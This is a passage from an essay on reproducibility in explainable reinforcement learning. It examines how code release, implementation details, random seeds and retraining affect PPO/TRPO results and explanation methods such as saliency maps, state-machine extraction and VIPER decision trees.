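Two of their findings apply to the Seaquest case. The problem they met most often, 12 times, was an ambiguous description of how a method or experiment was implemented, and the undefined distance between joystick moves is the same kind of problem. They also found that poorly documented data was associated with failure, while poorly documented code was not, so untidy code was still worth having. In offline RL the data are the recorded trajectories, and in other kinds of RL the environment generates the data. A game that has changed since the original study is therefore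 much like a dataset that no longer matches its description.

Gundersen and colleagues counted a paper as having code if code for at least one of its experiments was public. By that rule, the paper by Deshmukh and colleagues would be in the group with the 86% success rate, even though both repetition teams had to write most of the code themselves.

The papers in this study also predate nearly all XRL research. Researchers who shared code in those years may have been unusually careful, which might have made their results easier to reproduce even from the text alone.

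### Reimplementation by AI agents

If writing the code is mostly a matter of time, AI agents might be able to write it. *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce AI research from scratch. Its papers appear to include RICE, an XRL method that uses explanations to improve a reinforcement learning agent's training. *PaperBench* thanks Xinyu Xing, one of RICE's developers, and other researchers for validating the grading of their papers.

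*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes the grading as a tree of pass-or-fail criteria, written with the original authors, that breaks each paper into parts. A language model grades each criterion, and the score is the weighted total. Because the full test is slow and expensive, a lighter version called Code-Dev assesses only whether the code is a correct implementation, without running it or checking the results.

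A good score on the lighter version would be weak evidence that an agent had reproduced an XRL method. An agent could implement every step described in the trajectory paper, choose the obvious measure of distance between actions, and pass any criterion that the text supports. Its explanations would still differ from the published ones, and someone would have to run the program to find out.

A benchmark of this kind also depends on the quality of its criteria. *PaperBench* credits the researchers whose papers it uses with helping to develop them by clarifying methods and sharing additional materials. If people writing a marking scheme for a paper have to ask what was done, a person or program reimplementing the work from the text alone will often have to guess.

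More time might not solve this. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* limited two of its agents to an hour because earlier results had shown little improvement beyond that point. Agents have become more capable since 2025, and a stronger one might get further. But if the authors never recorded a softmax temperature, an agent can only recover it by trying values until the results match, which is a weak test of those results.

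### Is rerunning code a weak test?

Some researchers doubt that much can be learned from running the original code, since a rerun repeats any bugs. For example, a rerun would expose the duplicated column in the Seaquest tables if it came from a mistake in typing up the results. But if a bug in the analysis script caused the duplication, the rerun would print the same duplicated column and count as a success.

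Raff avoided released code because a programmer who has seen it may follow it where the paper gives different details or none. The new version then works, but it no longer tests whether the paper is complete. Raff argues that a scientifically sound and complete paper should be independently reproducible, meaning that someone can get the results from the description alone.

On this view, the comparison by Gundersen and colleagues is less impressive than it looks. They mostly reran the papers with code and reimplemented the papers without it, so the success rates of 86% and 33% come from different tests, and part of the gap exists because rerunning is easier. I suspect many advocates of code release would accept this and reply that the purpose of releasing code is to make the work easier.

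A rerun on new hardware with newer software and different seeds tests whether a result depends on the exact conditions in which it was first obtained. Gundersen and colleagues got any results identical to the published ones for only two of the seven papers with code. For the other five, the best outcome was different numbers that led to the same conclusion.

The stronger reply, in my view, is that the original code helps explain why a reimplementation gives different results, as it did for Sadek and colleagues with Seaquest. The original numbers might be wrong, the new code might contain a bug, the game might have changed, or the two teams might have chosen different temperatures. Sadek and colleagues could only list these possible causes because they didn't have the original code, which would have let them swap one component at a time until the results agreed.

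The trajectory method's explainer trains more agents, which also makes it unusually hard to tell an error in the explainer from one in the original agent.

The two tests can be combined. To test the description, a team could first write its own version from the paper, as Raff did. It could then open the released code only if the results disagree, to find the reason. For Seaquest, neither team had the code needed for this second step.

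## Experiments that change only the implementation

When Sadek and colleagues could not match the published Seaquest results, they had several possible explanations and no way to test them separately. In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the published algorithm fixed, vary the code, the seed or a detail that the paper leaves out, one at a time, and measure how much the results change. If the results barely change, the text of the paper can replace its code. Otherwise, a programmer who follows the text faithfully may still end up with a different agent.

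Most of these experiments come from ordinary RL and measure the agent's score. A smaller number measure explanations.

### Different seeds and different code

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and then averaged the runs in two groups of five. All ten used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The two average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), so a reader could easily have taken them for the results of two different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the main text doesn't explain the choice of this split. The experiment therefore shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but not how often it does.

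They also ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same network and settings, using five seeds for each. The table gives the average final return and its standard error. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot.

| TRPO code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from 2015 | 2674 ± 227 | 1939 ± 140 |
| rllab library | 1303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines library | 2828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

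The Baselines version of TRPO has the highest score on Hopper and the lowest on HalfCheetah, so no version is best on both. The choice of version therefore affects comparisons that use TRPO as a baseline. In the same tests, a newer algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), scored 2201 on HalfCheetah, 14% higher than the original TRPO code and more than ten times the Baselines version's score.

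The three programs differed in several ways at once. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) points out that Henderson and colleagues did not investigate which details were responsible.

### The details inside PPO

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) changed only the implementation of PPO, which its developers designed as a refinement of TRPO. PPO's main idea is clipping, which removes the incentive to make an action much more or less likely in a single update. The standard code also contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out.

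One of them is reward scaling. The program keeps a running total R of the rewards, discounted by γ, and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of all the totals so far:

Rₜ = γRₜ₋₁ + rₜ

scaled reward = rₜ / SD(R₁, …, Rₜ)

In the six-square grid world, where γ is 1, an agent that goes North twice from the bottom row receives −1 and then 9. The running totals are −1 and 8, and their standard deviation is 4.5. Dividing the reward of 9 by 4.5 gives 2, so the agent learns from a reward of 2 instead. The size of the reward affects the size of the updates to the network. Henderson and colleagues found that shrinking the rewards too much could stop an agent trained with another algorithm, DDPG, from learning at all.

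Even this description leaves open whether R returns to 0 between episodes. Suppose the agent plays a second, identical episode. If R returns to 0, the four totals are −1, 8, −1 and 8, and the final reward of 9 again becomes 2. If R carries over, the totals are −1, 8, 7 and 16, and the 9 becomes about 1.5. The procedure that Engstrom and colleagues print sets R to 0 once, at the start, and doesn't mention the end of an episode, so a programmer would have to look at the code.

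To measure the effect of such details, they switched four of the nine on and off in all 16 combinations, tuned the learning rate for each combination and trained agents with five seeds. The highest scores required three of the four: reward scaling, the way the network's starting weights are set, and a learning rate that falls over time.

They then added PPO's details to TRPO and removed them from PPO, training at least 80 agents for each average:

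| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

The released version of PPO includes the implementation details, and the released version of TRPO does not. Between these versions, PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When both algorithms have the details, PPO's lead falls to 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and TRPO wins by 224 on Humanoid. Most of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from the details. PPO with the details but no clipping also scored higher on all three tasks than PPO with clipping but no details.

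The Humanoid result probably favors TRPO slightly, because Engstrom and colleagues tuned the implementation details for TRPO but took PPO's from the standard code. They also conclude that the choice of algorithm made no significant difference once the details were the same. That seems too strong, because when both algorithms use the details, their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap on Walker2d or Humanoid.

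### Five public versions of one algorithm

By the 2020s most researchers could take PPO from a library instead of writing it. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, tested whether the choice of library matters. They gave five PPO implementations the same settings and trained five agents per implementation on each of 56 Atari games, 1,400 agents in all.

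Half of the agents trained with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines beat a professional human tester's score, compared with fewer than 15% of those trained with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their repository, so the instructions may be more at fault than the algorithm. A researcher who followed the example would still have trained the weaker agents. RLlib's low scores remained unexplained.

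The three stronger implementations also differed significantly from each other in nine games. In Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2.09 million points, against 0.88 million for Stable Baselines3 and 0.95 million for CleanRL. The cause was a difference in the limit on episode length. Baselines used an older package of game environments whose default limit was above 108,000 frames, while the other two used a newer package that stopped at 108,000. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit for Baselines, its Atlantis score fell to 0.85 million, and the significant differences disappeared in three of the nine games.

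Some of the other six differences may be false positives. Testing 56 games at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three significant differences even if the implementations were identical, and several of the nine results were only just significant. But developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more inconsistencies that could explain them. One was in value clipping, another of the nine additions that Engstrom and colleagues listed.

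Changing the implementation can also change a study's recommendations. Islam and colleagues recommended settings for DDPG in 2017, and Hundal and colleagues repeated three of the 2017 experiments with a different implementation. The recommended batch size was still the best, but the recommended network and reward scale, which had previously beaten all the alternatives, now tied with at least one. Hundal and colleagues describe these two results as flipped, but "tied" is more accurate. With five agents per setting, a tie is weak evidence that two settings are equally good.

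An XRL paper that describes its agent only as "a PPO agent" could therefore be explaining a strong policy or a weak one, depending on the library.

### Variation when the code stays the same

Some differences between two implementations' results would appear even if both teams ran the same program. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this variation between runs with far more runs than earlier studies. They trained 100 agents with PPO and another 100 with SAC on each of 59 tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed.

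With a failure rate of 30%, a team that trains five agents has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing no failures and a 16% chance of seeing at least three. So one team could honestly report that PPO always solves the task, while another team using identical code could honestly report that it usually fails.

Publishing the random seeds can make results easier to reproduce. In *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, the learning curves from five PPO runs with the same seed coincided, while those from five runs with different seeds varied widely. But the simulator was designed to be deterministic, and all ten runs used the same hardware.

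How researchers test a trained agent can matter as much as how they train it. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) reproduces a published controller that keeps learning while it operates. With learning on, its cost was 204.1, close to the original result, but it was 608.9 when the researchers froze the controller before testing. Freezing it also reversed the conclusion of a later robustness test. The same choice determines which policy a post-hoc method explains.

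### Why these results don't measure progress

Henderson and colleagues show experimentally that code contains information that papers lack. They also warn that wasted effort will slow the field down unless researchers publish their implementations. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. A test would have to compare what happens to methods released with and without code.

The history of PPO suggests that releasing code makes it possible to find discrepancies between implementations but does not ensure that anyone looks for them. OpenAI published the Baselines code in 2017, so anyone could have read the reward-scaling procedure about three years before Engstrom and colleagues measured its effect. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable, although popular implementations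 were public.

Reporting more implementation details in papers might also help reproducibility. Engstrom and colleagues describe all nine additions in about a page, and PPO would have been much easier to reimplement if its paper had included that page in an appendix. But authors have to know which details to report, and few would think to mention the maximum length of an Atari episode when it is a default in a package that someone else wrote.

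### Explanations from retrained networks

The same kind of experiment can measure explanations instead of scores. In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022) trained a small image network on 2,000 photographs to distinguish cats from dogs, with all seeds fixed. They explained its answers with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to each answer.

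Repeating the training on the same machine gave the same weights and explanations, but training on a different machine did not. A computer with a graphics card and one without produced networks with similar accuracy (84.9% and 83.6%) but completely different weights. One network classified a photograph of a chow as a dog with 88% confidence, while the other classified it as a cat with 76%, and the highlighted regions also differed. With a second network, switching between two processors with different numbers of cores was enough to change the classification.

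This is weak evidence about explanations in particular, because Leventi-Peetz and Östreich compared only a few images by eye, and a map that explains "cat" should differ from one that explains "dog". Their most useful result for code release may be that two large networks already trained by other researchers gave practically the same answers and explanations on every machine. Releasing a trained network avoids the variation that comes from retraining on different machines, which releasing the training code, even with every seed, does not.

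Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, used a numerical measure. They retrained image networks with a different seed, a different order of training images or a different dropout rate (the share of connections that training switches off at random). They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. If M is the classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the explanations is

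C = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|

averaged over pairs of networks. A classifier that can only guess has M = 0.5, which gives a consistency of 1. For two networks trained to read handwritten digits with different seeds, M was 0.973, so C was only 0.054. Average consistency was about 33% for neural networks and 94% for an older type of model, the support vector machine.

The networks' accuracy hardly changed between seeds, so a reader could not have detected the inconsistency from the accuracy figures alone. But the consistency measure is strict, because a classifier can learn to separate two sets of maps by small, regular differences that a person might never notice. A consistency of 33% therefore does not mean that a user would interpret two-thirds of the explanations differently.

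For agents, *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* provides the cleanest test, comparing policies that behave identically and differ only in their training seeds. The same saliency method produced different rankings of feature importance for some of these policies, and differences in behavior can't be the reason. The experiment shows that this happens but not how often. Agents that learn from rewards probably vary more, because each run also generates its own training data.

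*Why2Speak* (2026) compares two RL training objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithful explanations, using three seeds for each. On one measure of faithfulness, the accuracy objective scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness objective scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. A team that had used only the third seed would have concluded that training for accuracy makes explanations more faithful.

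Such repetition is unusual for saliency maps, which researchers typically make for a single trained agent and a few moments of play, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025). Beylier and colleagues used the same saliency method and test images to compare agents from four learning algorithms, and found that which objects the agents relied on differed by algorithm. They also repeated their main results with other saliency methods.

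### Swapping agents and explainers

If two teams disagree, they can vary the agent and the explainer separately, much as Engstrom and colleagues separated PPO from its details. Suppose two teams follow the same paper. Each trains its own agent and writes its own version of the same saliency method. On the same set of game images, their maps have an average correlation of 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. (All the correlations in this example are invented.)

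The teams have compared E₁(π₁) with E₂(π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the agents and E₁ and E₂ are the explainers. This changes both the agent and the explainer at once, so they now swap explainers and also compute E₂(π₁) and E₁(π₂). Each column below shows a possible outcome.

| What the teams compare | Agents differ | Explainers differ | Both differ | One combination is odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ and π₂, both explained by E₁ | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
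| π₁ and π₂, both explained by E₂ | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| E₁ and E₂, both applied to π₁ | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| E₁ and E₂, both applied to π₂ | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

If the agents are the cause, the maps disagree whenever the agent changes and agree when only the explainer changes. If the explainers are the cause, the pattern is reversed. In the last column, three maps agree and only E₂(π₂) differs. This could happen if π₂ relies on the score at the edge of the screen and E₂ handles the edges differently from E₁. Neither the agents nor the explainers alone would then account for the disagreement.

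The second team already has π₂ and E₂. What it needs from the first team depends on the combination:

| Map | What the second team needs from the first |
|---|---|
| E₁(π₁) | The saliency values as numbers, or both the trained agent and the explainer code |
| E₂(π₁) | The trained agent |
| E₁(π₂) | The explainer code |
| E₂(π₂) | Nothing |

The teams also have to use the same images, so the first team must share its recordings or agree on a common set.

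If the first team shares its saliency values and explainer code but not its agent, the second team can still run that explainer on its own agent to compute E₁(π₂). Comparing E₁(π₂) with E₁(π₁) shows the effect of changing the agent, and comparing it with E₂(π₂) shows the effect of changing the explainer. These comparisons separate the first two columns of outcomes. The second team can't test whether the explainers would also disagree about π₁ without the first team's trained agent.

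A correlation of 0.55 between agents also needs a baseline, which the first team can get by retraining its own agent with a new seed. This requires the training code. If the maps for its two agents also correlate at about 0.55, the second team's agent differs no more than an ordinary rerun would, and there may be no error to find.

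## Later tests of explanation methods whose code was public

A second team may need both the original agent and the original explainer to find out which one caused a mismatch, and XRL researchers have sometimes released both. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced a saliency method for game-playing agents. Its repository, Greydanus's *visualize atari* (2017), dates from October 2017 and includes trained agents as well as the code, which has an open-source licence. Two years later, another team tested the conclusions researchers had been drawing from saliency maps.

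Researchers have also re-examined state machines extracted from agents with memory, VIPER's decision trees, and policies written as short programs. If releasing code helps researchers correct errors in the field, these later studies should have relied on released code in some way.

### Blurring the screen

The agents of Greydanus and colleagues see each Atari frame as an image of 80 × 80 pixels. The method scores each small area of the frame by how far the network's output moves when a program blurs it. Let u be the list of scores that the network gives the possible actions, before it converts them to probabilities, and let u′ be the same list after blurring. The saliency of the blurred area is

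S = ½ ‖u − u′‖²

or half the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the scores for three actions are 2, 1 and 0.5 (these numbers are invented). If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1.5, the ball's saliency is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring a distant brick only moves the second score to 1.2, the brick's saliency is 0.02. The program repeats this at points five pixels apart, which makes 256 areas per frame. It makes a second map in the same way for the agent's estimate of its future reward.

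Saliency is calculated from scores instead of probabilities, so if blurring an area raised all three scores by 1, the area's saliency would be 1.5 even though no action would become more or less likely. Greydanus and colleagues define saliency using scores and add in a footnote that scores gave sharper maps than probabilities. A programmer working from the paper alone would therefore also use scores.

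Greydanus and colleagues then interpreted videos of the maps. Their Pong agent gave the ball little attention before its winning shot, so they inferred that it was exploiting the game's predictability. They concluded that their Space Invaders agent aimed at individual aliens. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce behind it. The maps suggested that the agent switched into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

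They also tested the maps on a case where the answer was known. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's preferred move, and trained "overfit" agents that could copy it. Control agents received random pixels instead. The two kinds of agent looked alike in play, but the maps showed the overfit agents attending to the added pixels. Of 31 students who watched both kinds play Breakout, 11 picked the control agent as the more robust before seeing the maps and 18 did afterwards. This is good evidence that the maps can reveal this kind of shortcut. They did not run a comparable check on their interpretations of the ordinary agents.

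### Moving the tunnel

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for saliency maps used to support claims about agents. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three were accompanied by any further experiment. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, all without a further experiment.

Their own tests changed the game itself, using ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. Clary and Jensen had helped develop ToyBox. Moving the bricks produces a legitimate position that the agent could encounter in play, unlike blurring, which produces an image that could never occur there.

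One test in Breakout shifted the wall sideways, tunnel included. If an agent attends to a tunnel because it aims at tunnels, the shifted tunnel should be about as salient as the original. But its saliency fell when the wall moved left and rose when it moved right. Mirroring the ball, paddle and bricks together did not preserve the pattern either, so saliency around the tunnel depended on the tunnel's position.

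This result counts against the idea that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel, but it doesn't show that the original saliency map was wrong. An agent that has only ever dug on one side may have learned something about that side of the screen, and a faithful map would then change when the tunnel moved. Atrey and colleagues assume that a learned policy should respond the same way to positions that mean the same thing to a person, but agents trained on very predictable games may often not. The Breakout test also measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so it didn't test the behavioural half of the claim.

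The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as salient as the player's character, so Atrey and colleagues altered it in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned fewer points, typically because it died early, while the saliency of the display hardly changed. The saliency maps correctly identified the display as important to the agent, but they did not show when changing it would harm the agent's performance.

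The last test concerned the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between an enemy's saliency and its distance, but their appendix shows weak negative correlations for the blur method over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. These ranged from −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies, so nearer enemies were somewhat more salient. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations lay between −0.13 and 0.13, and only one of the five was statistically significant. The tables support the case for experiments more strongly than the text does, because someone who only watched the agent play would have found a pattern that mostly disappeared under intervention.

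### Whose agent was it?

Atrey and colleagues trained new agents with a different algorithm, using OpenAI's public Baselines code, rather than testing the agents that Greydanus had released. Unlike the released agents, the new ones had no memory, and Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes to the game would not work well on agents that can memorise. They don't state where their saliency code came from. In the notation used earlier, they kept roughly the same explainer E and changed the policy π. That suits their purpose of evaluating a way of reasoning, but it leaves the original claim about the original Breakout agent untested.

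*Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for the software library xaitk-saliency, downloads the released Breakout agent from 2017, runs it in a newer version of the game and applies the library's own version of the blur method. The agent still plays well, scoring 258 points in the printed run. The tutorial notes that holes in the wall strongly affect the value estimate and suggests that the agent has learned to create them to earn a high reward quickly. The release made it easy to repeat both the method and this kind of inference, which Atrey and colleagues criticised. The tutorial doesn't mention their criticism and cites only the original paper.

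Because the code is public, anyone can also find a small bug in the tutorial. The tutorial calculates maps for frames 638 to 1238, but the code for the still image near the end looks up the map as if the first frame were 1020, so it shows frame 1070 with the map for frame 688. The video uses the correct maps, so the mistake doesn't affect the comment about holes.

With the same code, a researcher could mirror the bricks in a frame and give the edited frame to the released agent. This would be the closest test of the original claim, and everything it requires is public. Atrey and colleagues point out that their Breakout changes need only an edited image.

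### State machines that hid the agent's decisions

Koul and Fern, two members of the Greydanus team, were also involved in both stages of the next case. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) wanted to explain what agents with memory use it for. Such an agent carries a long list of numbers from one frame to the next, which people can't interpret directly.

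Their method trains two small networks to compress and then reconstruct the agent's memory and its summary of the screen. Each number in the compressed version is −1, 0 or 1. Inserting these networks into the agent limits its memory and its view of the screen to a finite number of combinations. The researchers can then write the agent as a Moore machine, a diagram in which each state has an action attached and the next observation determines which state follows. A standard algorithm merges states to give the smallest equivalent machine.

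For one Pong agent, this reduced 373 states and 372 observations to 3 states and 10 observations, and the score was perfect before and after. On artificial tasks with a known correct machine, the method nearly always found it. For some Atari agents, though, the extracted machines scored much lower than the original agent. The original Breakout agent scored 773, but no machine extracted from it scored more than 423, because the machines failed to press the button that continues the game after the first wall is gone.

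Koul and colleagues concluded from the small machines that the Pong agent reacts to the screen without using memory, that the Bowling agent ignores the screen, and that the agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing use both the screen and memory. The code repository dates from July 2018, four months before the paper, according to *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The repository may not have been public at first.

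Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states had obscured what the agents were doing. As an invented example, suppose a game always unfolds in the same way. The agent's actions are up, up, down, up, and between them it sees screens a, b and c, once each. Before merging, the machine is a chain of four states with no branches, which looks like a memorised sequence. But the agent never saw the same screen in two different "up" states, so nothing prevents the algorithm from merging them. The merged machine has two states. Screens a and c always lead to "up" and screen b always leads to "down", so the agent appears to react to the screen without needing memory.

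Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the full machine and counted its decision points, the states where the next state depends on what the agent sees. They then pruned the machine one branch at a time, keeping each change that maintained the score. They extracted two machines of different sizes for each game, and the table gives the number of decision points in each.

| Game | Conclusion of Koul and colleagues | Full machine | Smallest equivalent machine | After pruning |
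|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Uses the screen but not memory | 0 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Bowling | Ignores the screen | 5 and 5 | 5 and 3 | 0 and 0 |
| Boxing | Uses both | 0 and 0 | 19 and 14 | 0 and 0 |
| Breakout | Uses both | 4 and 5 | 8 and 11 | 0 and 0 |
| Space Invaders | Uses both | 102 and 35 | 30 and 11 | 0 and 0 |

In Boxing, the clearest case, the full machines had more than a thousand states and no decision points, but every state in the smallest machines looked like a decision. In Pong, the one decision point that Danesh and colleagues examined depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Removing the choice did not lower the score. All seven Atari agents they studied could play equally well by following a fixed sequence of actions, without using the screen.

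They compare such an agent to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number. A saliency map that highlighted the thermometer would be accurate, since the driver does look at it, but a person reading the map would probably assume that the temperature mattered for the journey.

The finding also supports the suspicion of Greydanus and colleagues that a Pong agent can win by exploiting a predictable game. It makes their claim about aiming in Space Invaders less certain, because a similar agent could keep its score without seeing any aliens. It does not test either claim directly, since the agents were not the ones that Greydanus released.

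The result holds only for games that play out identically every time. In a simulated Moon landing with random variation, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points from one machine and 19 of 249 from the other. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, the machines became too complicated to analyse easily.

Public code may have played little part in this correction, since Koul and Fern had developed the first method and presumably already had the code. The new study follows the earlier one's network design and training choices, and its Space Invaders score of 1820 matches the original agent's exactly, so the team may have reused that agent, though the Breakout score differs. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* is a clearer case of extending the method. It modifies the compression step so that engineers can formally check an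 agent's behaviour, and its description of the change doesn't depend on whose code the researchers started from.

### VIPER's trees

VIPER provides a useful contrast because Bekkemoen's tables record no public code for it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, give the method as a short procedure:

1. Start with a trained network and its Q-values.
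2. Play a number of episodes and record the states. The network plays the first round, and the most recent tree plays each later one.
3. Label every recorded state with the action that the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new sample from all the data, choosing states in proportion to the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the network's value for the state and the minimum is over the actions.
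5. Fit a decision tree to the sample with CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then keep the tree that performs best in a final comparison.

The tree plays in the second step because its mistakes take it to states that the network would never reach. Without labels for those states, the tree would have no guidance on how to recover.

The weight in the fourth step is the return the agent would lose by taking the worst action instead of the best one. In the six-square grid world, an agent in the bottom row has an expected return of 8 if it goes North and 7 if it moves sideways first, so the weight is 1 (assuming that walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is). In the middle row, the best return is 9 and going South reduces it to 7, so the weight is 2. VIPER would sample each middle-row state twice as often as each bottom-row state, and the tree would learn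 the middle-row states more reliably if it could not fit them all.

Many popular algorithms, including PPO, don't produce Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues replace Q(s, a) with the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the action. V(s) is then 0, and the weight depends only on the least likely action. If that action has a probability of 10%, the weight is 2.3, and at 0.1% it is 6.9. The weight therefore measures how unlikely the network is to choose that action, which may not match how much reward the action would lose. The paper includes this substitution, so a programmer can implement it without the original code. However, two studies that both use VIPER may weight their states by different quantities.

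Other researchers took up the method without obvious difficulty. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to tasks with several agents, calls it popular, and reprints the whole algorithm in an appendix. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cites the method eight years after it was published.

The main criticism is the size of the trees. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER is designed to match the network and does nothing to keep the tree small. A person can always trace the rules behind one action, but can't work through a deep tree unaided. In a tree ten levels deep, any single decision passes through only ten tests, but the tree can have 1,024 endpoints. The same paper notes that VIPER works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, so it can't directly describe a policy that turns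 a steering wheel by any angle.

These objections follow largely from the published procedure, since a reader can see without running any code that neither the weight nor the fitting step rewards a smaller tree. Running VIPER shows how large the trees become on a particular task, but a reimplementation would be enough for that. Measuring how readable the trees are is harder. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) approaches this by turning policies into programs.

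### Do programs generalise better than networks?

A program can also be the policy itself. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, then searched a small, readable programming language for a program that behaved as much like the network as possible. A survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), explains that a "sketch" written in advance limits the search to programs of a certain shape. A very simple result might be "if the car is more than a metre from the centre line, steer towards it; otherwise go straight". The survey says the programs scored lower than the networks but still performed satisfactorily.

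Later work often claimed that programs also cope better than networks with situations that differ from training, such as a new track. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined the experiments in four papers and found that networks could generalise just as well after simple changes to their training. These included using a smaller network with the same few inputs as the program, and changing the reward so that the agent learned safer behaviour, such as driving slowly.

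Both changes remove differences that had nothing to do with the form of the policy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network learns to take every bend on its training track at 100 km/h, while a program drives at 60. On a new track with a bend that is only safe below 70, the network crashes and the program doesn't. A network trained to drive at 60 would have got round too, so the result doesn't show that the program generalises better because of its form. Engstrom and colleagues exposed the same mistake when they separated PPO from its implementation details. The original comparison had changed several things at once, and the researchers credited the one they were interested in.

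Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs may still have an advantage, but that the usual tests are too easy to reveal it. They propose tasks that need a data structure such as a stack, a list from which the newest item is always removed first. An agent could use a stack to retrace its steps through a maze, for example. A program can handle a stack of any length, while a network might learn to handle only the lengths it was trained on.

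For this kind of re-examination, the environment and the code for the neural baseline would be the most valuable things to release, and the original program is probably the least important. Critics can train a new network, but they must use the same environment, inputs and test conditions, or its results can't be compared with the published scores for the programs. The baseline often gets the least attention in a paper because it is included only for the proposed method to outperform.

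### What the release contributed

It is hard to find a case among these four where the correction clearly required the code release. Atrey and colleagues could have written the blur method from its formula, and the environment they relied on was their own. Two of the original researchers helped correct the state machines. Critics could object to VIPER's trees based on the published algorithm. The cases still make it plausible that public code could help a field correct itself, because others can run a method under new conditions and find that a conclusion depends on something the first team hadn't varied.

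Released code may still have helped in ways that papers rarely mention. For example, researchers who reimplement a method can compare their version's output with the original's before criticising the method. Public software other than the tested method's own code also helped. Without the Baselines library, Atrey and colleagues would have had to write their own training code before they could begin.

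The cases are also well known because somebody went back to the original work, so they can't show how often that happens. To estimate a rate, someone could search for later tests of the methods in the 187 rows of Bekkemoen's tables by people outside the original teams, then compare the rows that have code with those that don't. The comparison would need to allow for age and popularity, because a famous method attracts critics whether or not its code is public.

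Besides VIPER, the trajectory-attribution method is an exception, because researchers repeated the work twice although most of its code was missing. Critics can also leave public artefacts unused for years. Atrey and colleagues collected eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues, seven of them about Pong and Space Invaders, but ran experiments on neither game. The Greydanus repository has offered the trained agents for download since 2017, so anyone could test whether the Space Invaders agent aims at individual aliens by removing its target from the screen and checking whether it still fires at the same spot.

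## Case histories of closed and open trained agents

Greydanus released trained Atari agents in 2017, but other researchers could have trained similar ones themselves. Training larger agents is often unrealistic for outsiders, so releasing the training code helps them much less than releasing the trained agent.

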